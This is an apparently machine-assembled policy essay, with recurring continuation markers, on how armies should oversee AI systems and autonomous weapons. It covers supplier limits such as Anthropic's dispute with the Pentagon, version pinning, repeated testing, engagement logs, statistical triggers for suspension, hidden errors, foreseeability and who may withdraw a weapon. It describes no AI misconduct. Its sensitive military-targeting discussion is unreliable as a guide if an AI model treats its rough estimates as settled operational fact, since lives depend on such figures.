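The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know things about their products that buyers don't. Anthropic has trained Claude and seen it fail, and the foreseeability principle would be pointless if the people with that knowledge could not share it. Manufacturers of aircraft and ammunition state the conditions in which their products are safe to use. A limit in a contract is also visible to the buyer, who can go elsewhere if they dislike it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

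The argument against is that elected leaders should govern the use of force, because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, made a more practical objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), which said that operations become uncertain when a supplier of critical software "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael said Anthropic had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone it for an exception in real time. If Anthropic did suggest this, officers were right to object, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company to approve an exception.

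How the military should treat a developer's limit depends largely on whether the limit is a warning about the product or a judgement about policy. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was mostly a warning. The military can reasonably demand the evidence behind such a warning, run its own trials and, if the model does well enough, have a named official take responsibility for setting the limit aside. But the burden of proof should be on whoever wants to use the model, and the Pentagon has published no evidence that any language model can safely direct lethal attacks on its own.

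The limit on surveillance was more of a policy judgement, which a legislature is better placed to settle. Until it does, a company may still decline to sell, and the Pentagon may decline to buy. But threatening to ruin a supplier for stating a limit gives other suppliers a reason to hide what they know. Supplier limits are a weak safeguard in any case, since they last only until the buyer finds a more accommodating company.

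### What a military buyer could require

Armed forces can impose their own limits without a supplier's permission. They could start by approving a model for narrow tasks instead of for "planning" in general. One approval might cover translating radio messages, and another summarising reports from a particular database. An agent could have permission to read and draft but not to send messages or request aircraft. These restrictions give testers something definite to test, although they remove some of the flexibility that makes the models attractive. Officers in a hurry will be tempted to paste other questions into the translation tool, so the software should block those questions where it can.

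A contract should also fix the model version. The versions of Claude that the Pentagon installed did not change by themselves, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluated each replacement before using it. The military can still upgrade under such a contract if the old version stays in use until the new one passes its tests. This addresses the appeals court's objection that the military cannot use systems "trapped in amber". The "version" should include the standing instructions, connected tools and settings, because changing any of these can change the answers as much as a new model does.

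Tests should run each prompt several times, shuffle the options, vary the countries involved and check whether the listed options leave out answers the model would otherwise give, as Jensen and colleagues recommend. Payne's results are a good reason to vary deadlines as well. Officers can also repeat questions in daily use. Suppose a model would recommend plan A in 80% of runs and plan B in the rest. An officer who asks once sees a confident recommendation either way. If he asks five times, he has a 67% chance of seeing both plans recommended and learning that the choice is closer than it looked. Agreement between runs does not prove that the answer is right, though, since a model that reads an outdated record may repeat the same mistake every time.

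The buyer should therefore require the system to link every factual claim in a summary or draft order to a dated document, and to keep a list of what the agent searched for, opened and passed over. The model's own explanation is no substitute, because it can be plausible yet have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In the example of the bridge, a second officer could search the unopened reports for any mention of civilians near the target. If he found the one about families crossing at dawn, the commander could still change the order before six o'clock.

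## Reviewing a system after use and deciding whether to withdraw it

If the commander had destroyed the bridge at six with families on it, his army would have needed to find out why the planning agent passed over the report about them, and whether other headquarters should keep using the agent. Armies face the same questions after any wrong engagement. They also need to review uses in which nothing seems to have gone wrong, because each use tests the original forecast of the system's behaviour in conditions that no tester could fully reproduce.

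### What to record

For every engagement, including those that the system or its operator broke off, an army needs to keep:

- the software version, with its settings, target library and conditions of use
- the sensor data from before and after the system picked its target
- the system's output, including how it classified the object and with what confidence
- a recording of what the operator saw, since the display may have left out something the system had detected
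- the time between the first alert and the decision
- the decision itself, who made it and on whose orders
- what the weapon hit, and how anyone knows

In a network of sensors and weapons, the record also has to identify the components involved in an attack. Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that the components that identify a target, validate it and fire may change with the circumstances. Without a record of which ones were used, investigators could spend weeks examining a sensor that had nothing to do with the attack.

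Video is easy to store, since half an hour of compressed footage takes up about a gigabyte. It is harder to preserve the record from a loitering munition, which destroys its own memory when it explodes. The munition can transmit its last pictures before it dives, unless the enemy is jamming it, and a second drone can sometimes watch from a distance. If neither is possible, the army may never learn what the munition hit, which is a good reason to set tighter conditions for missions that nobody can check afterwards.

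### Three mistakes in 500 uses

Suppose tests implied that a weapon would make a wrong engagement in 0.1% of uses, and an army then records three wrong engagements in its first 500 uses. At the forecast rate, it should have expected 0.5. If the forecast was right and the errors are independent, the chance of three or more is about 1.4%.

The chance that the forecast is right also depends on how good the tests were, so it need not be 1.4%. Suppose officials had been 90% sure of the forecast and thought the true rate was 0.6% if the forecast was wrong. Three errors are about 18 times as likely at that rate as at the forecast rate, so their confidence should fall to about 34%. If excellent tests had made them 99% sure, they should still be about 85% sure.

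Even so, they should stop using the weapon, or narrow its conditions of use, while they investigate. At a rate of 0.6%, the next 500 uses would produce about three more wrong engagements, whereas testers might need only a few days to examine the recordings of the first three.

The army has to count wrong engagements in the same units as the forecast. For the loitering munition discussed earlier, the forecast was a 0.1% rate per civilian vehicle encountered. If each of 500 missions passed 20 such vehicles, the army should expect ten wrong engagements. If it recorded three or fewer, it should suspect that some had gone unreported, because the chance of so few would be about 1%.

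The number of errors that will trigger a pause is best chosen before the weapon enters service, while nobody yet knows which number would keep it in service. The table gives the chance that a weapon reaches each trigger within 500 uses.

| Pause after | Error rate of 0.1%, as forecast | Error rate of 0.6% | Error rate of 0.6%, with one error in three reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One wrong engagement** | 39% | 95% | 63% |
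| **Two** | 9% | 80% | 26% |
| **Three** | 1.4% | 58% | 8% |

If an army waits for a third error before pausing a weapon's use, it will often miss one that errs six times as often as forecast, but pausing after the first error will often interrupt the use of a good weapon. The earlier trigger makes sense if a single error could destroy a bus. Any of these rules will produce false alarms. If 50 types of weapon all meet this forecast, at least one has about an even chance of reaching three errors in its first 500 uses. The trigger should therefore lead to an inquiry rather than automatic withdrawal.

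Whether to suspend the weapon or narrow its conditions of use depends mainly on what the errors have in common. If 50 of the 500 uses were in rain and all three errors happened then, the chance of that happening by coincidence is about 1 in 1,000. The chance is higher if investigators checked 20 possible patterns before finding this one, but the army could still reasonably ban launches in rain and resume them in dry weather. It would still be relying on its original tests, because 450 dry uses without an error show only that the error rate in dry weather is below about 0.7%. If the three errors have nothing obvious in common, nobody knows which conditions to exclude, and suspension is safer.

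### The mistakes nobody reports

All these calculations depend on the army finding out about its errors. The operator may see only an explosion, and the site may be behind enemy lines. A satellite picture can show a burnt van but not who was inside. Units may also record a dead man as a fighter only because the weapon attacked him, so a mistaken attack can be counted as a correct one.

An independent count helps to estimate how many errors the army has missed. Suppose the army knows of three wrong engagements and local journalists have documented four, two of which are on both lists. The army has found half of the journalists' cases. If it has also found half of all cases, the true total is about six (3 × 4 ÷ 2), which would make the error rate 1.2%, twelve times the forecast. The estimate is probably too low if the army and the journalists both tend to find the same conspicuous cases, such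 as strikes in towns.

The United States has lost much of its capacity to do this work. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that the Pentagon has cut its staff for preventing and responding to civilian harm to about 10% of their original number. Several regional commands lost their whole teams, and the department's specialist centre went from nearly 40 people to seven. In May, The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the centre lacked a data platform meant for tracking incidents. In August, The Intercept (2026) reported that the year's official account of civilian casualties covered a backlog of incidents from strikes in Yemen in spring 2025. The cuts were not aimed at autonomous weapons, but a delay of more than a year would seriously undermine a trigger based on the first 500 uses of a weapon fired every day.

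Commanders also have a reason not to search thoroughly for errors, since a unit that reports a third one may lose a weapon that protects its soldiers. Civil aviation has dealt with a similar problem. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty. An army could offer the same protection for honest mistakes, though not for crimes, and judge commanders partly on whether their reports match what outsiders find.

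### Was the failure foreseeable?

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS required states to have "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that may involve violations of IHL. The provision was still in the text two days before the group adopted its final report. According to the United Nations transcript, Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", and Ukraine argued that the duty does not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Mozambique wanted each state to decide how to carry out the duty.

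The provision is useful but too narrow for checking a forecast. If a munition mistakes an empty shed for a radar, the strike may be lawful, but the error is as informative as one that kills a family, so armies should investigate both.

Investigators can start by running the same software version on the recorded sensor data. If the software repeats the mistake, they can change one detail at a time, such as the light or the angle, until the mistake disappears. If it doesn't, they should look for a damaged sensor, interference or randomness in the software. These tests don't require the source code, which suppliers and governments guard closely. Before the September report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data (the United Nations transcript). But investigators may need the code to explain a mistake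 they have reproduced, so a buyer should secure access for them in the contract.

Suppose reviewers find that glare from wet roads causes the munition to attack one in ten of the civilian vans it encounters there. This may still have been foreseeable, even though nobody predicted it. The reviewers need to ask whether anyone already knew about the problem and, if not, whether a reasonable search would have found it.

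The answer depends partly on how hard the failure would have been to find in testing. If glare affects one encounter in 50, a hundred randomly chosen test passes have only an 18% chance of revealing the problem, but 30 passes on wet roads with glare have a 96% chance. Rain is an obvious condition to test, so if the army approved the munition for use in rain, this failure was foreseeable. It might not have been if the munition had failed only because of a rare chemical on the road that no one had reason to connect with its sensor.

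In civil cases, foreseeability concerns the kind of harm rather than the precise way it happens, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was badly burned when one fell in and caused an explosion. The boy won because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Blycha and colleagues infer that people who deploy an AI agent cannot excuse a harm by pointing to the agent's unpredictability, because that unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk.

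Their argument is persuasive against someone who launches a poorly understood weapon over a town. But if investigators define the harm too broadly, every failure becomes foreseeable, since any weapon might kill the wrong person. Investigators should describe the harm specifically enough that someone could have acted on the description. "Attacks vans on wet roads" is specific enough because a commander could have waited for the road to dry.

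Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. To correct for this, they could give outside experts the file as it stood the day before the launch, mixed with files from uneventful missions, and ask which missions the experts would have stopped.

Even if the first wet-road failure is excusable, a second is much harder to excuse, because by then the army knows about the glare, or would know if its units shared their reports.

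### Tracing responsibility

Several people may have contributed to the same failure. In the example of the wet road, investigators could ask:

| Person | At fault if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | They knew about the glare and did not warn the buyer | Fault reports and messages to the buyer |
| **Tester** | They tested only on dry roads but reported an error rate for all weather | The test plan and the weather on each day |
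| **Commander** | They launched in rain despite a dry-weather limit or an earlier incident report | The order, the forecast and the reports they received |
| **Operator** | They could see a civilian van, had time to stop the attack and did not | The screen recording and the timing of the decision |

The fault may also lie with someone who passed information between these people. Suppose the testers wrote "dry roads only", but a headquarters left those words out of the two-page summary it sent to commanders. The testers and the commander may both have acted reasonably, and the investigators should look at whoever shortened the report and whoever approved the summary. If everyone did what they reasonably could, the death may fall into the responsibility gap, but investigators should not conclude this merely because records are missing.

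An army usually needs separate safety and disciplinary inquiries. A safety inquiry has to find the cause quickly, and witnesses are more likely to talk openly if their answers will not be used to punish them. A criminal inquiry also has to establish intent, which may take years, and the weapon should not stay in use during that time.

### Two suspensions

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show why armies cannot wait for a full explanation before they act. Britain did not publish its summary of the Tornado inquiry until 2004, long after the second aircraft was lost. In the meantime, commanders had put the launchers on standby, and this restriction helped to cause the second loss. The Air Force then suspended the units' authority to fire, which left them without missile defence. A new restriction changes the system, so somebody should test it with the crew, even if only for an afternoon.

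A buyer can also suspend a supplier. After accidents involving the US Navy's autonomous boats in 2025, Reuters reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. The accidents happened in tests, when an armed force can do without a system much more easily than in the middle of a war.

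### Who can order withdrawal

In the United States, a commander can decline to use a weapon on a particular mission, and the head of a regional command can stop its use throughout the region. The service that owns the weapon can withdraw it from its own units, and the secretary of defense or the president can withdraw it everywhere. The Pentagon's test office can report that a weapon is unsuitable but cannot order its withdrawal, and military lawyers normally advise the people who decide.

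Directive 3000.09 names the officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons, but has no comparably detailed procedure for withdrawing them. A weapon may need a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, but three unexplained errors do not automatically trigger one.

In Britain, the defence secretary can order a weapon's withdrawal, and operational commanders can stop using it in their own operations. The Defence Safety Authority, which is part of the Ministry of Defence but independent of the military chain of command, investigates serious accidents and can prohibit unsafe activities. Military aircraft, including large drones, also have named "duty holders", who are personally responsible for managing risks to life and can halt routine flying. These arrangements were designed mainly to protect service personnel and the public from accidents, so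 they are less suited to deciding whether a weapon attacks too many civilians abroad.

Both countries therefore have many people who can withdraw a weapon, but nobody with a clear duty to do so when it does not behave as forecast. A defence ministry could give that duty to one named official outside the units that use the weapon. Use of the weapon would stop automatically once the agreed trigger for suspension was reached, and a commander who wanted it back before the suspension ended would have to explain in writing why going without it was more dangerous than using it.

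Sometimes the commander would be right. If the munition is the only way to destroy a radar guiding missiles at a city, the official might allow its use over empty desert while testers look for the fault. The argument for an exception would be much weaker if a crew could use Harop instead and look through its camera before the strike. Before restoring general approval, the official should require an explanation of the errors and fresh tests of the repair. If the repair changed the targeting software and the maximum error rate is still 0.1%, those tests could again require about 3,000 independent passes without a mistake.
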